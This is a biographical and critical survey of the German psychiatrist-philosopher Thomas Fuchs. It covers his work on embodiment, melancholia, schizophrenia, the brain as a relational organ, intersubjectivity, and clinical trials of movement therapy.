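# Thomas Fuchs, Heidelberg psychiatrist and philosopher of embodiment

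## Training in medicine and philosophy, 1981 to 1999

Thomas Fuchs, born in Munich in 1958, is a German psychiatrist and philosopher who holds the Karl Jaspers Professorship for Philosophical Foundations of Psychiatry and Psychotherapy at Heidelberg University. He has spent much of his career on illnesses that change a person's sense of the body, of time or of other people, and he argues from that work that a mind belongs to a whole living body, not to a brain alone. If he is right, a program without a living body has no mind, even if it talks well, which is why people who debate artificial minds read his work. In *Verteidigung des Menschen* (2020, in English *In Defence of the Human Being*), he objects that people now understand themselves on the model of their machines, while they treat machines and brains as subjects.

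### Phenomenology and the two German words for body

Phenomenology, which Edmund Husserl began at the start of the twentieth century, is the philosophical study of experience as people live it. A phenomenologist studying fear sets aside its causes in the brain for the moment and describes how the world appears to a frightened person, to whom the exits matter and the stairs look longer. This differs from looking inward at private mental states because experience is always experience *of* something, which Husserl called intentionality, so a description must include both the person and what the person is dealing with. The psychiatrist Philipp Gutmann, who later wrote a detailed criticism of Fuchs's early books, explains in *Anthropological psychiatry and philosophy of language* (2006) that Fuchs adopted the method to reach experience before the sciences trace it back to mechanisms.

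Wilhelm Griesinger declared in 1845 that mental diseases are diseases of the brain, and by the end of the century neuroanatomists held many of the university chairs in psychiatry. Karl Jaspers was a young doctor at the Heidelberg psychiatric clinic when he published *General Psychopathology* in 1913, and Gutmann dates scientific psychopathology from that book. Jaspers wanted psychiatrists to describe exactly what patients experience, such as hearing a voice or finding a thought in their head that seems to be someone else's, before explaining it. This began phenomenological psychopathology, the study of mental illness through changes in the structure of a patient's experience. Ludwig Binswanger, Erwin Straus and Werner Blankenburg continued this approach with long studies of single cases, and Fuchs works in their tradition.

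Much of his own contribution depends on a distinction between two German words for the body, for which English has no matching pair of everyday words. *Leib*, related to *Leben* (life), is the lived body, which one feels and acts through. *Körper*, from the Latin *corpus*, is the physical body, the same body as an object that people can see, measure and treat. In *Körper haben oder Leib sein*, Fuchs (2015) adopts the philosopher Helmuth Plessner's idea that a person *is* a lived body and *has* a physical one. Most of the time the lived body stays in the background, as when someone walks to the door without thinking about their legs. But when an arm goes to sleep, its owner briefly experiences it as a numb, almost dead thing to lift with the other hand. The arm is the same one as before, but its owner experiences it differently. Fuchs treats being a body and having one as two poles between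 which everybody moves all day, because two separate bodies would bring back the split between mind and matter that he wants to get rid of.

Embodiment here means the thesis that the mind depends on the whole living body and not on the brain alone. Fuchs holds a contested version, that the body helps to make an experience what it is, which goes beyond the undisputed point that brains need bodies to keep them alive. Enactivism is the thesis that cognition consists in a living being's activity as it deals with its environment, whereas a more traditional cognitive science would describe a brain processing inner representations. When a fielder runs to catch a ball, for example, the representational account is that the brain works out where the ball will land and directs the legs there. An enactivist would say that the fielder keeps adjusting the run so that the ball stays steady in view, and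 that the skill lies in this loop of looking and moving.

### Harvey, Descartes and the heart

Fuchs studied medicine, philosophy and the history of science from 1981 to 1988 and took a doctorate in medical history in 1990, according to Heidelberg University Hospital's *Prof. Dr. med. Dr. phil. Thomas Fuchs*. He trained in psychiatry at the Technical University of Munich from 1989 and qualified as a specialist in 1995. The hospital gives 1996 as the end of his Munich post. *Curriculum Vitae Prof. Dr. Thomas Fuchs*, from the Marsilius-Kolleg, Heidelberg's centre for interdisciplinary study, gives 1997, the year he moved to Heidelberg.

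The medical-history dissertation became his first book, *Die Mechanisierung des Herzens* (1992). The philosopher Marjorie Grene translated it as *The Mechanization of the Heart* in 2001, and its chapters went online in 2023. The book concerns William Harvey, the English physician who discovered that the blood circulates, and René Descartes, who accepted the discovery but disagreed with Harvey about what makes the heart move.

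Historians had often counted Harvey among the mechanists. In the chapter *William Harvey* (2023), Fuchs quotes Erwin Ackerknecht, for whom Harvey "analyzed man and beast as machines", and contrasts him with newer scholars, including Walter Pagel, who saw Harvey as a critical follower of Aristotle. In the opening chapter, *Harvey and Descartes* (2023), Fuchs says he aims to prove from Harvey's main works that his account of the circulation itself, and not just his general outlook, is vitalistic, meaning that Harvey credits living organs with powers of their own. Harvey's heart is a kind of living agent, whose muscle responds of its own accord when blood reaches it. Grene (2023) points out in *Translator's Foreword* that Harvey did argue from quantities at one point, which looks modern, but that he went back to Aristotle when he rejected the doctrines of Galen, the ancient authority on medicine.

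In *The Mechanical Aspect of the Circulation*, Fuchs (2023) describes how Descartes kept the circulation but removed the vital agent. Descartes admitted only geometric matter, without qualities, and the motion of its particles. He therefore explained the "vital heat" of the older medicine as a heat-producing reaction of particles, the same in kind as any process in lifeless matter. This reaction drives the heart as a motor, and through it the whole bodily machine. The "spirits" became a stream of particles in the nerves, and the circulation linked the parts like a transmission belt, with feedback. Descartes subordinated every organ to the central nervous system, whereas Harvey had kept the organs independent. Fuchs writes that Descartes reinterpreted the physiology he inherited "without gaining essentially new knowledge".

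In *The Mechanization of the Heart*, Fuchs shows that European medicine first adopted Descartes's account of the circulation rather than Harvey's. Around 1750 vitalism displaced this machine model, partly because the mechanists could not satisfactorily explain why the heart beats. Fuchs (2023), in *Vitalism and Mechanism Between 1700 and 1850*, credits Albrecht von Haller with the decisive role. Haller demonstrated that the heart works independently of the central nervous system. In 1801 Xavier Bichat even attributed the circulation to a "peripheral heart" and reduced the central heart to an extra stimulus. By the middle of the nineteenth century mechanism had returned, and a somewhat modified, not purely mechanistic form of it still dominates physiology. Fuchs (2023), in *A Look Ahead*, notes that the idea of a self-acting heart, which the nervous system only modulates, entered physiology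 on vitalist premises and has stayed there.

The book's conclusion is more cautious than a defense of vitalism. Fuchs thinks the vitalist and mechanist views keep replacing each other because the heart has both aspects, so any one-sided account eventually proves incomplete. A history of physiology cannot show that organisms aren't machines, but this one makes it plausible that the machine picture began as a decision about what may count as real, and that Descartes made this decision before the evidence supported it.

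### Old people and the euthanasia debate

Much of Fuchs's early clinical writing is about older people. His first paper listed in Heidelberg University Hospital's *Publikationen* (2024), from 1990, is about Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people with failing sight see things that are not there. In 1993 he reviewed delusions that accompany sensory impairment and, with P. Buttner, described the patients and their treatment at a psychiatric day clinic for older people. *Uprooting and Late Life Psychosis* (1994) is about the loss of a home. Two papers from 1999 compare late paraphrenia, a delusional illness that starts in old age, with depression, the first in terms of life events and the second in terms of patients' relationships and earlier personality.

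Time is a recurring theme in this work. Fuchs wrote with his colleagues A. Kurz and H. Lauter on the time perspective in treating depressed older patients in 1991, and on the patient's past, present and future as guidelines for the day clinic in 1993. A 1995 paper on memory in dementia takes its title from Proust. These topics are ordinary in the care of old people, but they also raise the phenomenological question of how someone lives in time when most of their life has passed.

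Fuchs had also written about hypochondriacal delusion in 1992, and a case from his practice shows how the distinction between the lived and the physical body can be applied clinically. For months the patient feared, without grounds, that a tumour would blind him. He constantly tested his vision and registered every sensation in his eyes, which produced tension, odd feelings and tears that he took for further symptoms. In Fuchs's reading, the man had turned the body he saw with into an object he monitored. More medical tests will not restore the lost trust, because no one can prove health by excluding every disease. Fuchs describes this trap well but leaves open why this man fell into it when another with the same worries does not.

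Between 1996 and 1998 Fuchs also wrote repeatedly against euthanasia. He published a newspaper essay whose title translates as "Abolishing suffering, abolishing the sufferers", and a paper with Lauter on the case of Boudewijn Chabot, a Dutch psychiatrist who had helped a grieving but physically healthy woman to die. His longest contribution was a 77-page chapter on the Netherlands and the ethics of killing in *Töten oder sterben lassen?* ("Killing or letting die?"), which he published in 1997 with Robert Spaemann, a philosopher who considered the dignity of the person inviolable. A second edition followed in 1998.

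According to the chapter *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Socrates already approved of a physician who would not treat thoroughly diseased bodies, and Christians and Jews later permitted letting the hopelessly ill die but opposed killing them. Fuchs wanted to keep this distinction between letting die and killing. In *The notion of "killing"* (1998), he separates three levels on which one can speak of killing: causality (what brings about the death), intention (what the doctor aims at) and motivation (why the doctor acts). Giving a lethal injection and switching off a ventilator can therefore differ on one level even where they look the same on another.

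Critics reply that the distinction between killing and letting die makes no moral difference. The American philosopher James Rachels gave the best-known version of this argument in 1975. In his example, one man drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Another man plans to do the same, finds that the boy has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels argued that the second man is no better than the first, although he killed nobody. If so, a doctor who may let a suffering patient die slowly may also end that patient's life quickly, which could be kinder.

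Fuchs's three levels offer a way to answer Rachels. Rachels's two men share a wicked intention and a wicked motive, so naturally they seem equally bad, whereas a doctor who takes a dying patient off a ventilator may intend only to stop a useless treatment. This answer is weaker when the doctor wants the patient to die, as a mercy. Some omissions are also very hard to tell from killing. A doctor who withholds all food from a patient causes death as surely as one who gives a lethal injection, only later. In such cases, a defender of the distinction between killing and letting die has to rely entirely on causality, or on a prior conviction like Spaemann's about the dignity of persons, which an opponent need not share.

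### *Body, Space, Person*

In 1999 Fuchs completed his second doctorate, in philosophy, at Munich and qualified as a university teacher of psychiatry at Heidelberg. His doctoral thesis was published in 2000 as *Leib, Raum, Person* ("Body, Space, Person"), a book of 419 pages. He had been interested in space for several years. In 1994 he interpreted Kafka's story *The Burrow*, about an animal that fortifies its underground home against enemies it never sees, as a model of the space a paranoid person lives in, and a 1997 essay contrasts bodily reality with virtual reality.

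Like the book on the heart, the thesis starts from Descartes, here from his division of the world into a thinking thing without extension and an extended world of bodies. Fuchs argues that this division left no place for the lived body. Physiologists study the body as an object and psychologists study mental states, but neither have a word for the body *from* which a person perceives and acts. He calls this lived body the "centre of spatial existing". Unlike a stone, which merely takes up room, a person has a "here" from which things are near or far, within reach or out of it, inviting or oppressive, even before anyone measures a distance. His central claim is therefore that a person is a bodily being in a lived space, and that the body anchors the person's relation to the world, including other people.

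Fuchs therefore begins the book by working out how the lived and physical body are related. He then describes several dimensions of space, which Gutmann lists and which overlap in any actual situation. Directional space is roughly the field in which a body can move and reach. The space of mood consists of atmospheres, such as the gloom of a room one has just entered. Personal space and life space involve other people and a person's own history. A companion volume of the same year, *Psychopathologie von Leib und Raum*, applies the scheme to depressive and paranoid illness.

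Gutmann's objection to both volumes is about language. Fuchs says that when fear "ties up one's throat", the phrase is not merely metaphorical, because there is no other way to express what happens. Gutmann rightly answers that the lack of another expression does not give the metaphor any special access to reality. He also finds it odd that Fuchs wants readers to test such phrases without prejudice for their literal force, since any test would take place in language. These objections reflect a larger disagreement, since Fuchs often writes as though people first receive impressions and then name them, while Gutmann holds that nothing becomes a definite thing for anyone until language has made it one.

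That larger claim is harder to accept, because infants feel hunger and pain long before they have words, and a numb arm feels alien whatever its owner calls it. Gutmann's argument does limit how confidently a phenomenologist can say that a particular description has captured the experience as it was before the description. But both men reject the sentence "my brain thinks." Fuchs calls it meaningless because it treats the brain as if it were a living being, and Gutmann adds that it mixes the vocabulary of biology with that of mental life.

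## Psychiatry at Heidelberg and the Karl Jaspers chair, 1997 to 2010

Fuchs moved to Heidelberg's psychiatric university hospital in 1997 as a senior physician, where he also took charge of the section for phenomenological psychopathology and psychotherapy. Heidelberg University Hospital dates his leadership of the section from 1997, other accounts give 2001, and Fuchs has said that the section began in 2000. In 1999 he completed his habilitation in psychiatry, the German qualification for teaching a subject independently at a university. According to Universitätsklinikum Heidelberg's *Eine Brücke zwischen Medizin und Philosophie* (2010), he earned it with a study of how mental illness changes the lived body and lived space, the subject of the companion volume to his philosophical thesis. In 2005 he became an *außerplanmäßiger Professor*, a professor's title without a chair.

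### Philosophy in the consulting room

Fuchs uses no philosophical vocabulary with his patients, he says in *What Is the Role of Philosophy in Psychiatry, Thomas Fuchs?*, a 2019 interview in the Finnish philosophy magazine niin & näin. Psychiatrists usually work through a list of symptoms, asking whether the patient hears voices, feels guilty or can still do their daily work. Fuchs thinks the answers are characteristic of an illness but give little idea of what it is like to have it. A patient may confirm that someone seems to be standing behind him without describing what it is like to walk down a street when he feels pursued by unknown enemies.

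Ordinary clinical work leaves too little time to fully explore experiences that patients have often never put into words, so Fuchs and his colleagues do this mainly in research, through long interviews. He finds that philosophy affects his psychotherapy most. In sessions, he tries to follow what happens from moment to moment between himself and the patient before he looks for anything underneath it.

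Fuchs disagrees with Freud about the unconscious, although he trained in psychodynamic therapy and still uses it. He thinks that what people do not know about themselves lies in their habits, posture and dealings with others, rather than in a basement full of wishes and images that only a psychoanalyst can interpret. For example, a man who has never admitted that he fears his father might lower his voice whenever an older colleague comes in. Other people can notice this, and he can learn to notice it himself. Fuchs is a little hard on psychoanalysts, since they also want patients to recognize an interpretation as true of their own lives.

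Fuchs takes from Jaspers the idea of a limit situation, in which a person's assumptions about how life should go break down. A mental illness can be such a situation or follow from one. But he criticizes Jaspers for stopping at the description of symptoms and ignoring the later phenomenology of the body. In his own accounts of depression and schizophrenia, Fuchs tries to show that seemingly unrelated symptoms belong to a single change in how a patient inhabits their body.

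### Depression and shared time

Piet Kuiper, a well-known Dutch psychiatrist, fell into a severe depression at 60. He later wrote that his worst thought was that even God could not help him, because God cannot undo anything. Fuchs (2001), in *Melancholia as a Desynchronization*, begins with Kuiper because this guilt is so odd. Its main feature is that nothing can make up for the fault, however small.

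Erwin Straus and other phenomenological psychiatrists had explained such guilt by an inner movement of life that slows down in the patient while the time of the world runs on. Fuchs keeps this description but objects that they treated a person's time as private. He starts from the time that people share. A mother and her baby fall into a common rhythm, two people in conversation match their gestures and glances, and whole age groups start school or retire together. People hardly notice this shared timing while it works. *Temporality and psychopathology* (Fuchs, 2013) gives the example of a child so absorbed in play that time does not seem to pass. Time becomes noticeable when someone is out of step, as when a hungry person waits for food or a widow sees everyone else's life go on. People usually get back in step by sleeping, forgetting, grieving or making amends.

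Fuchs thinks that people prone to melancholia, a severe form of depression, struggle to get back in step with others, so they try never to fall out of step. They are punctual, friendly and careful to owe nobody anything. When a death or a change of role requires them to grieve, they cannot. In his account, the social disturbance then becomes a biological one. The organism slows down or freezes, which he compares to the way some animals play dead. Sleep, appetite and hormonal rhythms go wrong, and the body becomes heavy and tight.

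Fuchs calls this last change corporealization. A healthy person reaches for a cup and thinks about the tea, whereas a depressed patient first has to overcome the weight of the arm. Some patients say it feels like an armoured vest around the chest. The patient's face also stops responding to other people's faces, so the patient no longer feels moved by them. In *Depression, Intercorporeality and Interaffectivity* (2013), Fuchs calls this a "detunement" of the body, like an instrument that no longer resonates with the others.

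The guilt follows from the loss of a future. When somebody close to us dies, we often feel guilty about small omissions because we had counted on making up for them later. Fuchs suggests that a melancholic patient is in this position towards everybody. Without drive or interest, the patient cannot imagine putting anything right in the future, so every past failure becomes final. In the most extreme cases this turns into delusion. One of his patients was convinced that all her relatives had died and that she had to live on for ever. Kuiper came to believe that he himself was dead and that the woman walking beside him only resembled his wife.

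This explains well why it rarely helps to tell such patients that their faults were minor. The evidence for the theory as a whole is thinner. Fuchs cites an experiment by Christoph Mundt and colleagues (1998), which found that depressed people overestimate how long intervals of time last. That fits the slowing of inner time that Straus had already proposed, but a laboratory test of how people estimate seconds cannot show that *shared* time comes first. The step from failed grief to a frozen body is also speculative. Fuchs grants that nobody has explained the mechanisms, and that depression can also begin in the body, through exhaustion or serious physical illness.

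A therapist could follow most of his advice for treatment without accepting the theory. Alongside drugs, light therapy or other biological treatment, he recommends a legitimate break from obligations, a regular daily routine and modest goals that the patient can reach soon. The therapist should raise the level of activity gradually and leave the work of grief until the acute illness is over.

### Schizophrenia and the body as a machine

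In *Corporealized and Disembodied Minds* (2005), Fuchs contrasted this heaviness with what happens in schizophrenia. He thinks that nearly everything people do depends on a tacit bodily familiarity, which patients with schizophrenia lose. A learner driver, for example, has to think about the pedals, but after some months can use them without thinking while talking to a passenger.

Fuchs and his Heidelberg colleague Sanneke de Haan worked this out in two case studies. One patient in *The Ghost in the Machine* (de Haan and Fuchs, 2010) is S.N., a 22-year-old man who came to the clinic with unexplained pain in his skin, bones and joints. He suspected that his girlfriend could read his thoughts. He had also lost the sense of his own body, his face and voice had become strange to him, and his arm sometimes moved further than he wanted.

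S.N. felt so clumsy that he began to watch himself. When he climbed stairs, he thought out each step before taking it. In conversation he thought about every word as he said it, until his sentences became tangled and he fell silent. De Haan and Fuchs call this hyperreflectivity, the attempt to deliberately control what normally happens automatically. It gave him some control but also distanced him from his own perception. He felt as though his eyes were cameras at the front of an enormous head and he was far behind them. Walking towards a bench at the central station, he observed his body as if it were a robot.

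At other times he did the opposite. In a job putting tyres on a workbench all day, he could switch off his mind and let his body work, and he compared the relief to a runner's high. De Haan and Fuchs call this hyperautomaticity. They distinguish it from ordinary habit, because someone who cleans the house while thinking of something else still steps around the bucket and does not feel like a machine. The second patient, L.N., said he had only complete automatism or complete control. Both men lacked a dancer's ability to move easily between the two, correcting her feet for a moment and then going back to dancing.

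In terms of the earlier distinction, the lived body has become a physical body that the patient operates. The paper's title comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who used the phrase "ghost in the machine" to mock Descartes's theory of the human being, which he thought was wrong about everyone. De Haan and Fuchs use the phrase to describe what it is like to be ill, which suggests that Descartes's theory fits a breakdown of experience better than healthy experience.

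Fuchs (2010), in *The Psychopathology of Hyperreflexivity*, also describes self-observation as a result of the illness that often contributes to it, because the more closely patients monitor an action, the less fluent it becomes. This matters in the dispute with psychologists who trace schizophrenia to a failure of higher-level thinking, such as a failure to recognize one's own thoughts as one's own or to theorize about other people's minds. De Haan and Fuchs reply that healthy people rarely theorize about such things, and that S.N. and L.N. theorize all day because they have lost something more basic.

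S.N.'s account supports this order of events, since he says he started to watch his movements because they had become clumsy. But a neurologist could say that a fault in his motor control came first and caused the loss of bodily feeling. De Haan and Fuchs also chose the two men because their descriptions were so typical. S.N. had smoked cannabis until two months before he came to the clinic. L.N. grew up in Iran, and De Haan and Fuchs take the men's different cultural backgrounds as a sign that the process is elementary. But L.N. had lived in Germany since he was 16 and had briefly studied computer science, so both men could have taken the image of the camera from the same technical culture. The cases make it plausible that the symptoms are connected, but they cannot establish what causes them.

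Fuchs later gave more weight to relations with other people. *Schizophrenia and intersubjectivity* (Fuchs and Röhricht, 2017) describes three disturbances: loss of the basic sense of self, loss of smooth bodily functioning, and disconnection from intercorporeality, his term for the direct bodily attunement between people through gaze, gesture, posture and voice.

The philosopher Anthony Vincent Fernandez objected to the distinction on which Fuchs built both accounts. He argued that *Leib* and *Körper* each cover a mixture of phenomena, separated five senses of embodiment, and asked Fuchs for stricter definitions. The two illnesses illustrate the problem, because Fuchs uses the same word for nearly opposite changes in them. He says that a depressed patient's leaden leg has become a physical thing, but the patient feels the leg all too well. If the lived body is the body as one feels it, the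 leg ought to belong to it. S.N.'s body, on the other hand, became a thing because he had stopped feeling it.

Fuchs replied in the nine-page *Response to Fernandez, "The phenomenology of psychopathological embodiment"* (2016). His older idea that being a body and having one are two poles gives him a partial answer, since a leg between the poles can be both intensely felt and in the way. But it does not explain how heaviness differs from strangeness, so Fernandez was right to ask for finer terms. The image of the ghost has a related problem, because a mind without a body would not feel other people's gazes, yet S.N. says they affected him almost physically.

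### The brain as an organ of relation

Fuchs set out his account of the brain in *Das Gehirn – ein Beziehungsorgan* (2008, "The brain, an organ of relation"), which he revised and extended for the English edition, *Ecology of the Brain* (2018). He opposes the view that the brain constructs the world a person experiences. In *Hirnwelt oder Lebenswelt?* (2011), he describes this as a common conviction among neuroscientists, some of whom write that we see only what the brain believes to be there.

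The philosopher Diego D'Angelo, in his review *Thomas Fuchs: Ecology of the Brain*, sets out two arguments against the view that the world we experience is a construct of the brain. The first is that a map represents a town only to someone who can read maps, so a picture of the world inside the brain would need someone to understand it. The theory would then presuppose the person it was supposed to explain. The second is that scientists know about brains because they look at scans and discuss them with colleagues in a shared world. If that world were a construct of the brain, the brain on the scan would be one too, and it could hardly serve as proof that everything else is an illusion.

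The argument about the scientists counts against the claim that all perception is illusion, but not against the more modest claim that the brain builds a largely accurate model of real things. Many cognitive scientists would also have a standard answer to the argument about maps, which is that a state in a rat's brain represents a place if it varies with the rat's position and helps the rat find its way, whether or not anyone reads it. Fuchs therefore needs an account of his own. In *Wege aus dem Ego-Tunnel* (2015), he himself warns against merely defending subjective experience as an unconquerable citadel.

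Fuchs begins with the living person, who can be approached in two ways. A frightened man feels his chest tighten and wants to leave the room, while a doctor measures his pulse and stress hormones. For Fuchs, the man's fear and the doctor's readings are two aspects of one living being, and neither description translates into the other. He replaces the old problem of how a mind connects with a body with the question of how the lived body and the physical body belong to the same life.

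Fuchs adds that "no side of the coin impacts the other". D'Angelo finds this hard to accept. Fuchs agrees that there is no consciousness without a brain, and it seems strange to say that something so necessary has no causal effect. Fuchs could answer that a sedative acts on the whole living person, so the calmer pulse and calmer mood are two aspects of the same change. That answer is consistent, but as D'Angelo says, Fuchs asserts the point about the coin more than he defends it.

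Fuchs does allow for causes that run in circles. Cells make up an organism, and what the organism does shapes its cells. The organism and its environment also act on each other. When a woman practises the piano, the connections in her brain change, which lets her try harder pieces, and playing those changes her brain again. Singling out the brain as the real cause of her playing would be arbitrary. His account of depression already included such a circle, in which withdrawal from other people disturbs the body's rhythms and the disturbed body makes their company harder to bear.

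Fuchs calls the brain a mediating organ because of its place in these circles. Living things moved towards food and away from danger before any of them had a brain. He builds here on the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela and their concept of autopoiesis, in which a living system continuously makes and renews its own parts. As organisms became more complex, they needed a nervous system to integrate what they sensed and did. In his view, the brain connects the parts of the body with each other and the body with its surroundings. Fuchs speaks of "resonance" between them rather than representation, and he ascribes consciousness to the whole organism as it interacts with the world.

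The philosopher Alvin Goldman raises the most serious objection. He accepts that the body influences thought but holds that it does so only through the brain. A tense stomach can make someone judge a stranger harshly, but only because nerves carry signals of the tension to the brain, which represents it. If the brain received the same signals without the stomach, the judgement would presumably be the same. Phantom limbs and dreams seem to support him, since people can feel pain in an arm they no longer have, and can experience running and falling while their bodies lie still.

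Valeria Bizzari, who worked at the Heidelberg clinic and also reviewed the book, replies that Goldman reduces the body to a simulation in the head. Goldman could agree with that, so the better reply draws on the circles. In Fuchs's account, the brain constantly regulates the same heart, gut and muscles that send it signals, and he counts these organs as "carriers of subjectivity too". Giving an isolated brain the same signals would require something that responded to all its outputs as a body does, moment by moment, which would amount to a substitute body.

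This makes Goldman's separation of the brain from the body look much more questionable. But it shows only that a brain needs something body-like to interact with. To argue that a substitute for the body would have to be alive, Fuchs has to rely on his further claim that experience is an activity of life itself, which a follower of Goldman has no obvious reason to accept.

### The Karl Jaspers chair

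In early 2010 Fuchs completed a second habilitation, in philosophy, with *Das Gehirn – ein Beziehungsorgan*. By then he was leading the European research network DISCOS and, with the geneticist Claus Bartram, a Heidelberg forum for biomedicine and cultural studies. On 1 May 2010 the university appointed him to its new Karl Jaspers Professorship for Philosophical Foundations of Psychiatry and Psychotherapy.

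According to Universitätsklinikum Heidelberg, funding for the chair came from a state innovation fund called "Medicine and Society", the university's Centre for Psychosocial Medicine, and money the university had from the German programme for excellent research. The hospital called it the first chair for philosophy and psychiatry in Germany. Jaspers had worked in both subjects at Heidelberg, but he had left the clinic when he became a professor of philosophy. The new chair combined the two subjects, and Fuchs was now formally qualified to teach both.

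Fuchs wanted the chair to support research on the phenomenological, anthropological and ethical foundations of psychiatry, psychology and neuroscience, and he hoped to turn it into a national centre. He saw its main teaching task as educating doctors, psychologists and neuroscientists in philosophy and introducing young philosophers to psychiatric and neurobiological questions. He considered a presence in both faculties indispensable for this. He announced his inaugural lecture on hyperreflexivity, "Zuviel Denken" ("Too much thinking"), for 23 July 2010 in the university's old assembly hall.

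## Research networks, clinical studies, honours and later books, 2007 to 2026

Fuchs was already leading the research network DISCOS ("Disorders and Coherence of the Embodied Self") when he took the chair. The network ran from 2007 to 2011, and its members studied what holds a person's bodily sense of self together and how illness breaks it up. Nine European centres in philosophy, neuroscience, psychiatry and developmental psychology took part, according to Marsilius-Kolleg's *Prof. Dr. Thomas Fuchs*. The case studies of S.N. and L.N. date from these years.

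From 2008 to 2011 Fuchs also coordinated a German project, funded by the Volkswagen Foundation, on the brain as an "organ of interrelations". It dealt with abilities that children develop only through other people. A baby is able to learn any language, for example, but needs somebody to talk to it.

A second European network, TESIS ("Towards an Embodied Science of Intersubjectivity"), ran from 2012 to 2016, according to a profile of Fuchs from the James M. Houston Centre. It studied how people relate to each other, and the Heidelberg group used part of the money to test a treatment. Fuchs also coordinated a Marsilius-Kolleg project on "Embodiment as a Paradigm of an Evolutionary Cultural Anthropology", which extended the embodied approach to human culture and its evolution.

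### How people understand each other

When a colleague comes back from a meeting and slams the door, most of us know at once that she is angry. Many psychologists would say we apply a theory of how people behave, roughly that people slam doors when they are angry. This view is called theory theory. Simulation theorists think we put ourselves in her place, find that we would be angry, and conclude that she is too.

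In *Enactive intersubjectivity*, Fuchs and De Jaegher (2009) object that both accounts treat us as spectators who have to work out what is going on in a hidden mind. They think that we usually just see a person's anger in how she moves, and that we seldom only watch her. We ask what happened, she snaps at us, we back off, and our understanding of her mood depends partly on what we did. De Jaegher (2010) states the thesis bluntly in *Life and social cognition*, a set of slides from her time in DISCOS at Heidelberg: "social cognition is not in the head, but in the interaction".

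Their account starts with coordination, by which they mean a non-accidental correlation between the behaviour of two systems, which arises because the systems affect each other or because something else affects both. Coordination can be one-sided, as when Charlie Chaplin in *Modern Times* adjusts to an assembly line that does not adjust to him. Two people carrying a table down a staircase adjust to each other, without planning the path or being able to say afterwards who set the pace. When one slows at the turn, the other feels it through the table and lifts her end, which lets the first swing round.

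Fuchs and De Jaegher think such partners don't need to be perfectly synchronised. People drift in and out of synchrony all the time, and each learns something about the other from the small failures. The exchange can also develop a momentum that neither person controls, as when a couple always end up fighting although both have the best intentions.

They think meaning can arise in the interaction itself. For example, a small girl hands her father a toy, he hesitates, she quickly takes it back, and a game of teasing begins. Neither had a joke in mind that the other had to decode. De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo had called this "participatory sense-making" in 2007 and described it from outside, as the behaviour of a system with two agents.

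Fuchs and De Jaegher added an account of how interaction feels. A practised driver feels the road under the tyres, as if the car belonged to their body. With another person, this extension of the lived body goes both ways, which Fuchs and De Jaegher call mutual incorporation. A tennis player feels the thrust of the opponent's stroke and begins to respond before the ball has left the racket, while the opponent does the same. If one player feints, the connection breaks, and the other notices again that the opponent has their own plans.

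A baby of six to eight weeks smiles and coos at her mother, the mother answers and waits, and the baby takes her turn. The mother's smile draws a smile from the baby, and smiling makes the baby feel some of what her mother feels. The baby therefore shares her mother's mood before she knows that her mother has moods. Fuchs calls this bodily bond intercorporeality, a term he takes from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. He thinks adults still understand each other on this basis, and that they fall back on theorizing or imagining when someone's behaviour puzzles them.

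The turn-taking is good evidence against the idea that all social understanding needs a theory of other minds, since nobody supposes that an eight-week-old baby has one. Fuchs and De Jaegher also rely on the finding that newborns imitate faces, which is much less secure. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues followed 106 infants through their first weeks and reported in 2016 that they found no such imitation, though the researchers who first reported it dispute their methods.

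The case against simulation is weaker against theorists who place simulation in the brain, below awareness. Fuchs and De Jaegher reply that a model is only a model for someone who takes it as one. As with the earlier argument about maps, the answer is that a brain state can function as a model without anyone reading it. The people with the table may stay in step because each brain predicts what the other person will do next. Fuchs and De Jaegher therefore show that psychologists had neglected the interaction and that it can produce meanings neither person brought to it, but not that the brain plays no part.

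### Movement as a treatment

Fuchs believes that schizophrenia weakens the bodily familiarity on which contact with others depends. If so, talking may be the wrong way to begin treatment, and patients might gain more from moving together. He and his colleagues tested this idea on negative symptoms, so called because something is missing. The patient's face and voice become flat, and speech, drive and pleasure diminish. Antipsychotic drugs do little for these symptoms.

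*Overcoming Disembodiment* (Martin, Koch and colleagues, 2016), a trial with Fuchs as senior author, randomly assigned 68 outpatients from three centres in and around Heidelberg to movement therapy or a waiting list. The 44 in the therapy group had 20 sessions over ten weeks, in groups of up to eight. Each session opened and closed in a circle, with a warm-up, a set task and free creative movement in between. The other 24 took their medication as usual while they waited. The clinicians who rated the symptoms did not know which group each patient was in.

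The therapy group's average score, on a scale from 0 to 120, fell 20.65%, from 28.6 to 22.7. The control group's rose from 18.4 to 24.9. Martin and colleagues concluded that such therapies are "highly effective" and belong in the daily routine of clinics.

That is far too strong. The therapy group was by chance much more ill at the start, and the two groups ended up about two points apart. Very high scores tend to fall and low ones to rise when measured again, so one would expect some of this pattern without any therapy. When Martin and colleagues adjusted for the starting scores, the overall effect remained (p = 0.03) but did not meet the stricter threshold of 0.01 they had set because they were testing several scores. The effects on flattened emotion and on attention, which they had linked most closely to the loss of bodily self-awareness, disappeared.

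Martin and colleagues had calculated that they needed 90 patients, but they recruited only 68, and 21 of those dropped out. They therefore had to estimate many of the missing scores statistically and gave up the planned follow-up. The therapy group met twice a week, while the controls got no comparable company or attention. As background evidence, they cite an experiment by Dana Carney in which a dominant posture changed people's hormones and their appetite for risk, but Eva Ranehill and colleagues found neither effect when they repeated it with 200 people in 2015.

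A larger trial controlled for the effect of company by comparing body psychotherapy with Pilates. In *Effectiveness of group body psychotherapy for negative symptoms of schizophrenia*, Priebe and colleagues (2016) assigned 275 outpatients to 20 sessions of one or the other. At the end the groups differed by 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −1.11 to 1.17), and they concluded that the therapy has no clinically relevant benefit. The result is more striking because Stefan Priebe and Frank Röhricht had reported large effects from an earlier, small trial with a single therapist. Röhricht also co-wrote the manual that the Heidelberg therapists followed and, later, the 2017 paper on schizophrenia with Fuchs.

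Pilates also makes people attend to their bodies, so the trial compared two embodied treatments, and the result doesn't show whether both helped or neither did. Even so, if an ordinary exercise class does as well as a therapy that specialists designed around the disturbed bodily self, the theory has not helped anyone choose a treatment. The body psychotherapy group did improve slightly more in expressiveness, where Fuchs would expect a change, but this was not the main outcome.

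This removes what would have been the best practical argument for Fuchs's description of schizophrenia, but it doesn't refute the description, because someone can describe an illness correctly without having a cure for it. Bryl (2018), in *The Role of Dance/Movement Therapy in the Treatment of Negative Syndrome*, still called the findings on dance therapy inconclusive, and her own trial had only 31 patients.

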